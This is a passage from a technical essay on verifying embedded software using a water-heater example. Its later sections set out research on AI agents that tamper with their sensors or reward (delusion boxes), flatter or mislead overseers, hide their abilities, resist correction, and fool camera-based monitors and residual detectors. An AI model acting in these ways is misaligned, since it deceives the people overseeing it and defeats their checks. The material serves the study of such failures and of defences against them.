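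If the worst program that meets the specification fails, the engineers can tighten the specification until every program that meets it passes, using a calculation like that of Jeannin and colleagues. Or they can analyse the actual program in the loop, which may be safe because of properties that the specification doesn't require. If the actual program reproduces even one failure under conditions that can occur, it is unsafe.

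A verdict in its favour also needs evidence about the assumptions, and the formula for the descending aircraft shows what evidence to look for. At 22.5 feet per second, the gap stays at 100 feet or more if the pilot pulls up at 8.7 feet per second squared or more. Flight recorders can show how often pilots pull up that hard.

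## Whether the listed inputs and outputs are complete

An influence that nobody thought to list is harder to deal with than one engineers know to ask about, such as how hard pilots pull up. The proofs described so far assume that only the listed inputs affect the program, and that the program affects the world only through its listed outputs. Replacing the program with the worst one that obeys its specification doesn't test this assumption, because the proof still assumes that nothing else disturbs the computer running the replacement.

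### A circuit that used unconnected parts

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that a computer designed by trial and error. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It ran on a field-programmable gate array, a type of configurable chip. Thompson made 100 of the chip's cells available, with one input, one output and no clock. The task is hard without a clock because a cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while the tones repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second.

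The search began with 50 random configurations. A program loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored its output. It then kept the best configuration and produced 49 others by recombining and randomly changing the better ones. After about 4,100 rounds, the best circuit made no visible mistakes.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without changing the circuit's behaviour. The working circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Fixing the output of one of these still made the circuit fail badly. Thompson suggests that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A verifier working from the wiring diagram would have proved that these cells could be removed.

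Temperature also affected the circuit. During the search the chip stayed within 5 °C of about 31 °C. The output for the 10 kHz tone became unsteady when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, and the output for the 1 kHz tone became unsteady when he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows.

The designer's list of inputs was incomplete because it contained the tone but not the temperature. The unconnected cells lie inside the boundary, so even a complete list of inputs would not have included them. The error in their case was in the description of how the circuit turns inputs into outputs, and a proof relies on that description as well as on the list of inputs.

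### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar search on a board with ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave without an incoming signal, so the only listed input was the power supply.

Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial and picked up radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The circuits amplified these waves, which were steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score.

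The scoring program measured only the output, so it couldn't distinguish a circuit that generated a wave from one that relayed it. A specification that requires only a 25 kHz output has the same weakness. The laboratory's computers were also broadcasting, an output that nobody had listed.

Other circuits depended on their surroundings in ways that were even harder to foresee. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was measuring them, because it gave the current a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

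Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the influences its programmer put in. The same limit applies to the world models in closed-loop proofs. A search through every state of a model that leaves out radio waves will never find a failure that radio waves cause, so testing whether the list is complete requires physical equipment.

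### What these circuits cannot show about ordinary equipment

A commercial heating controller is unlikely to behave like either circuit. The searches rewarded anything that raised the score, even if it made the circuit rely on the room or on one particular chip. Thompson explains that conventional engineers instead divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts can interact, and avoid arrangements in which the components would stop behaving as logic gates. They usually add a clock, so that each gate has time to settle at 0 or 1 before another gate uses its output.

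The evolved circuits were too fragile for most practical uses. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Bird and Layzell report that replacing an oscillator's transistors with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30%. The experiments show that unlisted influences exist and can be strong enough to carry a signal, but they don't show how often such influences matter in equipment designed to suppress them.

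### Disturbance errors in ordinary memory

Programs rely on memory isolation, which means that using one memory address doesn't change the data stored at another. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that isolation can fail in commercial memory chips. As manufacturers made memory cells smaller, it became harder to stop them from interfering with each other electrically.

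According to the group's later summary, *RowHammer* (2016), 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested had such errors. The modules came from three major manufacturers and dated from 2008 to 2014. The oldest module with errors was from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 had them. The researchers were deliberately trying to cause errors, so the figure doesn't measure how often modules fail in normal use.

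If the tank's heating program shared a computer with other software, another program could in principle change the stored threshold just by using its own part of the memory, even if every listed input were correct and neither program contained a mistake. Manufacturers catch most memory faults fairly easily, but Kim and colleagues say that a test to find every fault of this kind could take days or weeks. Other researchers have since used these faults to take over entire computers, so a fault that almost never happens by accident can still matter if someone causes it deliberately.

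### What a proof about a program is about

Computer scientists were arguing about what a proof of a program establishes decades before these measurements. John McCarthy's *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), which he had last presented in 1962, calls a program a mathematical object whose properties are mathematical facts. McCarthy compares testing a program on examples to checking a theorem by substituting numbers, and wants programmers to write proofs that a computer can check.

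De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), argued that proofs of program correctness would never play the part in software engineering that proofs play in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use it, and hardly anyone would do this for a long and tedious proof about a billing system. They added that real programs keep changing and have complicated specifications. These objections to the usefulness of proofs would apply even if hardware were perfect. Software that checks proofs has since answered part of the first objection, but it doesn't make specifications simpler.

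The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor that year. He later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. He also thought it offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic idea that only verification's most naive supporters held, though he conceded that there were quite a few of them.

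In 1960 an American missile warning system mistook the rising moon for a massive attack. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving that the program met its specification would not have prevented this. A program works with a model of the world, and its specification normally uses the same model. If the people who made the model forgot about the moon, the program can meet its specification and still raise the alarm. The moon's echo arrived by radar, as a missile's would, so the list of inputs was adequate, but the system misinterpreted the echo.

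The objection most relevant to unlisted channels comes from the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that deductive proofs can concern only abstract machines. Only observation can show whether a physical computer behaves like the abstract one, and observation never gives the certainty of a proof. Memory disturbance illustrates his point, since a theorem about memory addresses remains valid even when charge leaks from a real chip.

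Defenders of verification can accept most of this. Hähnle's *Program and Code* uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for the executable thing that creates signals in a computer, and relies on the distinction to refute a well-known claim that verification is impossible. On this view, a proof about the program establishes a fact about the mathematical object, and applying it to the code requires a further premise about the machine. Engineers' calculations about a bridge likewise concern idealized steel, and a crack in a real girder doesn't refute them.

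This seems the right reply to anyone who concludes from Fetzer's argument that verification is pointless. But it depends heavily on the premise that the computer runs the program as written, and the memory survey shows that people can overtrust this premise for years before anyone publishes why it is less secure than they thought.

It is harder to tell how much this matters in practice. The blog egdaylight quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as writing that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If she is right, people who want fewer accidents should usually examine the requirements before the circuit board. Her claim may not apply to deliberate attacks, though, because an attacker will look for whichever weakness the engineers neglected.

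### The machine that interprets the software

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to the separation between software and hardware itself. He thinks that describing an AI as a software mind in a hardware body repeats Descartes's division of mind from matter. He represents the situation informally as

f₃(f₂(f₁)),

where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it and f₃ is the environment in which it pursues its goals. What happens in the environment depends on f₂(f₁), so a claim about the performance of f₁ alone is incomplete.

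Bennett's main example is AIXI, which gives shorter programs more weight. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the weights depend on the choice of idealized computer. The proofs that AIXI is optimal also depend on this choice. AIXI may be optimal if we measure its success using the same idealized computer, but not if we use another.

A much simpler program can show the same dependence. Suppose the tank's sensor reports the temperature in thousandths of a degree as a 16-digit binary number, so 59 °C arrives as 59,000. One processor reads such numbers as ranging from 0 to 65,535. Another uses the first digit for the sign, so it reads the same digits as 59,000 − 65,536 = −6,536, or about −6.5 °C. The instruction "heat if the reading is below 58,000" is safe on the first processor, but on the second it heats water that is already too hot.

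A verifier can handle this by including the interpreter's rules in the theorem, just as the tank proof included the assumption that the computer runs the program as written. Bennett's objection therefore weakens claims that software is intelligent in itself more than it weakens conditional proofs. Even with f₂ in the theorem, someone still has to check whether the physical processor follows f₂.

Bennett's alternative makes the agent part of the environment and describes both in terms of states and facts about states. An agent's inputs and outputs are then statements in a vocabulary, which is normally finite. This removes the division between software and hardware, but someone can still leave the temperature of the circuit board out of the vocabulary, just as they could leave it off a list of inputs.

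### Whether channels exist in physics

Two commenters on the online forum LessWrong disagreed about whether a complete list is possible in principle. One argued that the laws of physics contain no inputs or outputs, and that a computer's ports are arrangements of matter like everything else. An agent such as AIXI can't take into account the falling anvil described earlier, or an observer who learns what it is computing from the heat it gives off.

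The other commenter replied that channels are real at a higher level of description. Ants communicate by pheromones and people by smoke signals, although neither appears in particle physics. Engineers use the ideal gas law every day even though they know no gas obeys it exactly. A person's head gives off about 30 watts, and people ignore the effects when planning their day. The commenter also pointed out that an agent can't check for every possible malfunction, because a malfunction might affect the checking. They asked how an agent could decide anything if nobody had defined what it can do.

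The first commenter agreed that channels are a useful abstraction but said that abstractions fail under some conditions. By then, the disagreement was less about physics than about how often this abstraction fails badly enough to matter.

Engineers can rely on the ideal gas law because they know roughly where it breaks down, at high pressures and low temperatures, and how large the error is. A list of channels would deserve similar trust if it came with the conditions under which it holds and a limit on how much it leaves out. Those conditions can change with what the list is used for, as the tank's list of outputs shows. The electricity the heater uses reveals roughly when people have had baths. This hardly matters to the water temperature, but it might matter a great deal to a family that doesn't want burglars to know when the house is empty.

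### Naming channels, closing them or bounding the leak

One response is to add whatever was missing. Thompson's circuit could have temperature as a second input, and its specification could require correct outputs only between 26 and 36 °C. The earlier test compared commands in a hot and a cool room, and to check whether these additions are enough, an engineer could also vary everything else that might change within the permitted conditions. But the engineer can vary only the things they think of, and few people would have thought of the soldering iron. Adding an input also means that the proof must cover every value that input can take.

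Engineers can instead build hardware that closes the channel. The tank's program could run on its own computer, with a shielded case, a filtered power supply and memory that corrects errors. To test the unit, they should apply disturbances stronger than any it is expected to meet and check that its commands don't change. They should repeat some runs with the instruments disconnected, in case the instruments have become part of the circuit. To look for unlisted outputs, they can place a receiver or a power meter nearby and see whether its recordings help them guess the program's secrets better than chance. These protections may close a channel only partly. Kim and colleagues found that simple error correction cannot prevent all disturbance errors, because several can occur close together.

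The third option is to leave the channel slightly open and prove a limit on what passes through it. Infiltration measures such a leak in bits, but the probability of a harmful error is often more useful for a safety proof. Kim and colleagues propose that the memory's controller restore neighbouring data at random moments. They calculate that this would leave 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors a year even under the most hostile conditions, with an average slowdown of 0.2%.

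A calculation like this depends on how much disturbance the weakest part of the memory can withstand, which is hard to measure. *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) reports that the tolerance of a single row of memory changed unpredictably over 100,000 repeated measurements on each tested chip or module. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) found that up to 12 rows in one module could fail at a level of disturbance that might have seemed safe after a single round of testing. A bound therefore needs a margin below the lowest measured tolerance and a physical reason to think the margin is wide enough.

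Counting failures in use can support an upper bound on the rate of harmful errors, but it takes many tanks. If n tanks run for a year without a harmful error, and errors are independent and equally likely in every tank, we can be 95% confident that the yearly rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one tank in a thousand has such an error each year, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 tanks to run for a year without one. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the 3,000 homes, and an attacker could choose different ones.

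The owner can avoid much of this work for water temperature by fitting a heater too weak to overheat the tank, but that wouldn't keep the family's bath times private.

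## Whether sensor readings can show what happened

Even if nothing disturbs the computer, the heating program depends on its sensor being in the water. Suppose the sensor slips out of its pocket and hangs beside the tank, where the air is at 20 °C. It now correctly reports the air temperature every minute, and the program commands heat each time, as its specification allows. A full tank that starts at 20 °C passes 60 °C after about 140 minutes.

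Somebody reading the log might notice that the temperature never rises despite two hours of heating commands. But a burnt-out heater would produce the same log if the sensor were still in the water, and the water would then be cold and harmless. No calculation from the log can therefore tell these two cases apart.

### States that give the same readings

Control theory has a test for whether readings can reveal a system's state, the list of numbers that describes its present condition. In a linear system, a matrix A turns each state x into the next one, and a matrix C turns the state into readings y:

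xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ and yₜ = C xₜ.

(Known commands add known terms, which we can subtract.) A system that starts in state x₀ gives the readings Cx₀, CAx₀, CA²x₀ and so on. It is observable if no two starting states give the same sequence of readings. For a state of n numbers, this is true exactly when the matrix with the rows

C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹

has rank n, where the rank is the number of independent rows.

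Hot water floats on cold, so a tall tank can have a hot upper layer and a cooler lower one. Suppose the layers are equal in size, the heater is off and the only sensor is in the lower layer. Let ℓ and u be the number of degrees by which the lower and upper layers are warmer than a room at 20 °C. In this simplified model, some of the lower layer's heat moves up each minute, but none comes down:

ℓₜ₊₁ = 0.98 ℓₜ and uₜ₊₁ = 0.01 ℓₜ + 0.99 uₜ.

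With the state written as (ℓ, u), C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.98, 0). The second row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1, not 2. If the lower layer starts at 50 °C, the sensor reads 50.0, 49.4 and 48.8 °C in the first three minutes whether the upper layer is at 55 °C or 75 °C. If the 60 °C limit applies to all the water, these readings can't show whether the tank is within it.

In a real tank, a little heat does move down. If the lower layer also gained 0.001u each minute, CA would be (0.98, 0.001) and the rank would be 2. Two exact readings would then reveal the upper temperature through

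u₀ = (y₁ − 0.98 y₀) / 0.001.

But dividing by 0.001 multiplies any error by 1,000, so a reading that is wrong by 0.1 °C makes the estimate wrong by about 100 °C. A long record helps if the errors are random. The rank test shows only whether perfect readings would be enough, not how accurate real ones have to be.

### Calculating what no sensor measures

Someone who trusts the equations and knows the starting temperatures can calculate the upper layer's temperature without measuring it. If both layers are at 20 °C after a refill, the commands determine how much heat has gone in, and the equations determine where it has gone. A mistake about the starting temperature fades with time. If the upper layer was 20 °C warmer than assumed, the error shrinks by 1% a minute, to about 1 °C after five hours.

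This is checking by model, and it can fail in a way that checking by measurement can't. Suppose a previous owner fitted a second heating element near the top of the tank. The upper layer could then be far hotter than the equations predict, while readings from the sensor below still matched the predictions perfectly. A thermometer in the upper layer would have shown the error.

### When some of the sensors are wrong

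The monitors described earlier, which hand control to a simple baseline controller when danger is near, also depend on sensor readings. A robot's safety filter may stop the arm when it detects a person in the way, but it does nothing if the camera misses the person. Al-Eryani (2026) points out in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that published guarantees for such monitors assume either that the monitor receives the true state or that its errors are random with known rates.

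Al-Eryani studies a mobile phone network, where many measurements come from handsets the operator doesn't control. Suppose up to q sensors may report anything and the rest are exact. Then a monitor that interrupts the main controller only when necessary can guarantee safety if and only if the system remains observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

The number is 2q rather than q because we don't know which sensors are wrong. If two thermometers in a well-mixed tank read 50 °C and 70 °C and one of them is wrong, it could be either. Adding a third thermometer lets us identify the wrong one. With q = 1, we can remove any two of the three and the remaining one still gives the temperature.

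The monitor needs to know only enough of the state to decide whether the system is safe. In the two-layer tank, the single sensor is enough if the limit applies only to the lower layer. In Al-Eryani's model network, the monitor can tolerate one false sensor if it must determine the whole state, two if only outages in individual cells matter, and three if only the total load matters. Trusted sensors can help more. Three counters inside the base station, which no handset can influence, determine the state by themselves. They raise the number of tolerable false sensors from two to six, so every other sensor may be false. However, when Al-Eryani estimated the network's equations from data, an error of less than 1% changed the number of false sensors the monitor could tolerate by a factor of three. The two-layer tank shows how this can happen, since a tiny flow of heat changed its rank.

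When the condition fails, a monitor can still check every state that fits the readings and switch to the baseline controller if any of them is dangerous. For the tank, a monitor that allowed for a fallen sensor would have to stop the heater after 140 minutes of heating from 20 °C, whatever the readings were. This would keep the water safe, but it would leave a household that had been running baths all morning with cold water.

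### Agents that can change what they observe

The heating program gains nothing when its sensor falls out, but a program that learns to maximize a score computed from its readings might gain a lot. Suppose such a program earns a point for every minute the reading is between 50 and 58 °C, and it can also control a small heater clipped to the sensor. It could earn every point by heating the sensor while the tank stayed cold.

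Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs a delusion box. Part of each action is a program d, which the box applies to the environment's output before the agent receives it:

oₜ = d(aₜ, oᵉₜ),

where oᵉₜ is what the environment sends, aₜ is the agent's action and oₜ is what the agent observes. They compare four idealized agents modelled on AIXI:

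- An agent that maximizes reward programs the box to report the highest possible reward.
- An agent whose goal is to observe certain things sends itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success.
- An agent that tries to predict its observations sends itself predictable ones.
- An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself.

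For the agent that maximizes reward, the argument takes a few lines. Let p be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box, and let r be the average reward it can earn honestly, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), since in a world without a box the agent might at best earn 1. The agent therefore uses the box once

p > 1 / (2 − r).

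If the agent can earn 0.5 honestly, it switches when it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to become that sure, and they call their results arguments, not rigorous proofs.

### Scoring the world instead of the observations

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes computing the agent's score in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then scores the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard notes that a movie changes what a person sees but not what they believe about their dogs in the next room.

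Hibbard tests the idea on an environment of three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. The agent observes s and v and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses r, which it never observes but can work out because r always equals the previous value of s. The values of s follow a predictable sequence, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that s takes the opposite of its expected value. The agent can overwrite its observations, but it would then have to extrapolate the sequence from memory, and after about 70 steps the sequence has probably been disturbed at least once. The agent leaves its observations alone because overwriting them would make its guesses worse.

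An agent has an incentive to keep observing only while it is uncertain. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model has no further need to observe. A heating program that was certain of its model would have no reason to keep reading its sensor, so it would miss a plumber draining the tank.

Hibbard shows by examples that some agents avoid deluding themselves, but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. Before the agent has learned its model, the designer also has to describe what it should care about, and that description must later match the right thing in the model. This is easy for "the variable you can't observe" in a world of three variables, but much harder for "John Smith is healthy". The model can also be wrong in more ordinary ways. According to *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, an agent that mistakes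 a pistol for a hair dryer has a more serious problem than self-delusion.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways of corrupting a reward. An agent can change the program that computes the reward, or it can feed that program false information. A self-driving car would be doing the latter if it found a bug in its GPS receiver that made it appear to have arrived, and then stopped driving. They write an observation as

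Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ describes how the sensors relate to it. For the tank, Θ would record whether the sensor is in the water or in the air. The agent tampers with its inputs if it moves Θ outside the range that its designers intended.

To stop an agent from rewriting its reward program, designers can have it judge all future events by its current program. It then gains no reward by installing a more generous one. But it may resist people's attempts to correct the program, unless it also plans as if such corrections would not affect its later choices.

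Hibbard's remedy for false inputs is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. According to Everitt and colleagues, the reward program must interpret those beliefs correctly, and the agent's history must contain enough information to form them, since beliefs can't contain more information than the history they summarize. Rewarding the heating program for its belief about the upper layer would therefore achieve little if its readings contained no information about that layer.

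They also find that it matters whether the agent and the reward program share a sensor. If they do, the agent has some reason to keep it accurate, because it needs the information to act well. With separate sensors, the agent could falsify the one that determines its reward and still get accurate information from the other.

### Goals about consequences and goals about structure

All these goals are consequential, meaning they concern the effects of the agent's choices on the world, its observations or its own memory. An agent can instead have a structural goal, which concerns the function the agent implements. "Keep the water hot and below 60 °C" is a consequential goal, while "be a program that heats only at readings below 58 °C" is a structural one. An agent with the structural goal succeeds even when the sensor is hanging in the air, so it has no reason to pull the sensor out of the water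 or to put it back.

The difference matters more for an AI system that tries to please a human overseer. If its goal is to get approval for each action, it can gain by flattering or misleading that person. If its goal is to implement whichever function the overseer would approve of, it has no direct reason to influence them. They would probably reject an openly manipulative function, but might approve of one that only looked safe. The designers also have to decide how much weight to give each possible input when comparing the agent's function with the ideal one. If the inputs that people actually send get the most weight, the agent may do better by hiding its abilities so that people send it only easy questions.

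Like a specification at the interface, a structural goal removes one motive for tampering by leaving out the outcome. People who care about the outcome still need a way to find out what happened.

### A diamond that only looks safe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video they rate highest. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. In some of them, the video looks perfect even though a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or somebody has tampered with the camera.

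To predict such a video, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so in some sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can train it only on simple cases where they know the right answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

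- The direct translator finds out what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

The two reporters give different answers only when people would be fooled, which is when the answer matters. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes. In the tank example, the reporters would agree about the water's temperature while the sensor was in it. Once the sensor fell out, the human simulator would go on reporting 20 °C.

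Like the engineer who calculates the upper layer's temperature, the predictor has an advantage because it uses a model and a record of actions as well as the sensor. If neither the actions nor the observations contain any information about the diamond, the predictor can't determine where it is, and no reporter can get the location from the predictor. The AI system's messages are a poor substitute for its internal calculations. Al-Eryani argues that a monitor that reads only agents' messages can't tolerate even one corrupt agent, because it has no information from outside the agents' reach.

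### Experiments on detecting false measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the diamond example as a short computer program. A list called a vault contains an object called a diamond, and lines of code representing a protector and a robber then change the list. Three measurements test for the diamond's shine, hardness and name. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector has rewritten the code behind the other two measurements so that they always come out positive. All three measurements are then positive even though the vault contains no diamond.

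The task is to train a language model to recognize such cases, using some programs whose measurements are known to be right and many more whose measurements may be wrong. In the second group, one in five programs with three positive measurements had lost its diamond. The researchers' methods beat simple baselines on most of their four datasets but did worse than a model trained on the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

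A related approach looks for unusual activity inside a model. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the vault problem, describes the aim as separating predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that it will only appear to. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two small language models to answer correctly when a name such as Alice appeared in the question and to use a faulty rule of thumb when a name such as Bob appeared. They trained detectors on the models' normal activity, using easy "Alice" questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the "Bob" cases among hard questions.

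The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a random faulty case as more unusual than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best average scores were 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on the other, from detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test questions. No detector worked well on every model and task. When the researchers used 32 names instead of the original two, detection on one model got worse or stayed the same on every dataset but one, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from noticing an unfamiliar name.

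*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a simpler secret. The researchers trained a language model to give hints about a word without ever saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. They could tell when a method had worked because they already knew the word, whereas people watching the vault on camera couldn't check an answer about the diamond that way.

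One common way to detect false sensor readings is to compute the residual, the gap between the actual readings and the closest set of readings that the physical model allows. According to *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026), the size of the residual can't reliably distinguish false readings from normal ones when the false readings stay close to what the model allows. For example, two thermometers in a well-mixed tank should agree, so an error of 5 °C in one produces a large residual, but the same error in both produces none because they still agree.

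Other detectors look for sudden changes. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) tested one that measures how fast and how erratically each reading changes. A constant shift doesn't affect how fast a reading changes. When the false readings were shifted in a way consistent with the physics, the detector did no better than chance on a real industrial plant, and hardly better in most tests on a simulator.

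*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reports that detectors that look only for statistical irregularities performed much worse when the false readings agreed across sensors. Every method tested was also late to detect an error that grew slowly over 30 days, because in any one hour the error was smaller than the normal variation. If the tank's sensor drifted by 0.1 °C a day, the daily rise and fall of the water's temperature would hide the change, but in ten days the drift would reach the 1 °C error that the safety proof allows.

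### What another sensor can settle

An extra sensor helps if it would read differently in cases that the existing readings can't separate. For example, a meter on the heater's cable would show 2 kW if the sensor had fallen and nothing if the heater had burnt out.

Where sensors are placed can therefore matter more than how many there are. Ten more thermometers in the tank's lower layer would leave the rank at 1, but a single thermometer in the upper layer gives a rank of 2, even without the original thermometer. The upper layer receives heat from the lower one, so its temperature carries information about both.

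Extra sensors protect against faults only if they don't all fail together. Suppose each of two thermometers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping out of the water in a given year. If they slip independently, the chance that both slip out in the same year is 1 in a million. If one clip holds both and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking that year, they are 100 times as likely to fall out together because the clip breaks as they are to slip out separately. Both would then read 20 °C, and their agreement would seem to confirm that the water is at that temperature.

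Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them alone, because a capable enough AI system might find a way to fool them all at once. They consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. One precaution is to keep one sensor out of the system's reach, never give the system its readings, and use it only for checking. If the designers train the system on the results of those checks, they give it a reason to fool that sensor too.

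## Writing a formal specification for an embedded agent

A thermometer that the program can't reach is useful only if somebody has decided what should happen when it disagrees with the program's own sensor. That decision belongs in the specification, next to the assumption the thermometer tests. Until now a specification has covered one interface, but an agent that is part of the physical world benefits from a wider document that makes a claim at each of several measurement points and shows how the claims depend on each other. The program's maker is then responsible for the commands, and the owner can still see how those commands keep the water below 60 °C.

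### Contracts

Engineers write such claims as assume-guarantee contracts. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a part's surroundings and G is what the part guarantees if A holds. If M describes everything the part can do, the part meets its contract when

M ∧ A ⇒ G.

A sensor's maker might guarantee readings accurate to 1 °C, assuming the sensor is in water between 0 and 60 °C. The guarantee doesn't cover readings taken in air or in water at 80 °C.

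One contract refines another if it can safely take the other's place. (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if

A ⇒ A′ and A ∧ G′ ⇒ G.

The new part must work everywhere the old one had to, and perform at least as well there. A sensor accurate to 0.5 °C in water between 0 and 90 °C meets both requirements, so a plumber can fit it without anyone repeating the proof about the water. A sensor accurate to 0.1 °C but only up to 50 °C fails the first, because the water in this tank is often hotter.

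Composition joins parts together. Two parts with contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) fit together under an outside assumption A if

A ∧ G₂ ⇒ A₁ and A ∧ G₁ ⇒ A₂.

Whatever one part needs must come from the other part or from A, which somebody else has to ensure. The pair then guarantees both G₁ and G₂, though if each part relies on the other, this also requires one condition about timing.

The thermostat software of Shankar and colleagues is a composition of this kind, with delays between its parts. Message timing would matter for the tank too if the sensor were a separate unit. Suppose the sensor sends a reading every 58 to 62 seconds, a message takes up to 1 second to arrive, and the program also runs every 58 to 62 seconds. By Shankar and colleagues' rule for message age, a reading can be 63 seconds old when the program uses it, and the heater may then stay on for another 62 seconds. Heating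 20 kg of water for 125 seconds warms it by almost 3 °C, so the highest safe switch-off setting drops from about 57.5 °C to about 56 °C. A sensor contract therefore has to limit the age of the readings as well as their error.

### Three contracts for the tank

In the simple version of the tank, the program reads the sensor directly every 60 seconds. Three contracts are enough with a setting of 57.5 °C, which allows for any mass of water from 20 kg up.

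| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The computer runs the program as written, and a reading arrives every 60 seconds | The program commands heat for the next minute only if the latest reading is below 57.5 °C |
| Heater and sensor | The sensor is in the water, and the water has never been above 60 °C | Each reading is within 1 °C of the water's temperature; the heater supplies at most 120 kJ in a minute with a heat command and nothing in any other minute |
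| Water | At least 20 kg, evenly mixed, starts below 59.9 °C; heat comes only from the heater, at most 120 kJ a minute, and none in a minute that begins with the water at 58.5 °C or more | The water stays below 59.94 °C |

If the water is at 58.5 °C or more when a minute begins, the sensor reads at least 57.5 °C, so the program doesn't command heat and the heater supplies none. In any other minute the heater supplies at most 120 kJ. The first two rows therefore imply the third row's assumption about heat. The requirement then follows from the earlier calculation that a minute of heating warms 20 kg of water by at most 1.43 °C.

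If the water passes 60 °C, an investigator can look for the first false statement in the table. If somebody drained the tank to 15 kg, that statement is the assumption about mass, which neither the program's maker nor the heater's maker agreed to ensure. The specification should therefore name a person responsible for each assumption remaining after composition. The installer might be responsible for the mass of water, and the household for not adding another heater.

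### Guarantees that depend on each other

The reasoning in the table is circular, because the sensor's accuracy depends on the water never getting too hot, which in turn depends on the sensor's accuracy. Such reasoning can go badly wrong. Suppose a tank has two heaters from different makers, and each maker guarantees that its heater is always off if the other one is always off. Both heaters could always be on without either maker breaking its contract, because each guarantee applies only if the other heater is always off. The two guarantees therefore don't imply that both heaters are off.

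The computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out in the 1990s when circular reasoning of this kind is sound. Each guarantee has to outlast its assumption by one step:

if A held at every step before n, then G holds at every step up to and including n.

With contracts in this form, both heaters do stay off. If either ever came on, there would be a first step n at which this happened. Both were off at every step before n, so each maker guaranteed that its heater would be off at step n too, which is a contradiction.

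The tank's contracts are in the right order in time because each guarantee depends only on what came earlier, beginning with the starting temperature. The water's temperature up to a sample determines whether that reading is accurate. The reading determines the command, which determines the heat, which determines the temperature up to the next sample. A model could lose this order by treating a reading and the minute of heating after it as simultaneous.

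The rule works for guarantees that can only fail at a definite step, but not for promises that something will eventually happen. If two people each promise to light the boiler eventually, provided that the other eventually does, both can wait forever without breaking their word. So a requirement that the water should eventually be hot needs a separate argument. It is usually easier to give the requirement a deadline, because then any failure happens at a definite step.

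### Checking the model against measurements

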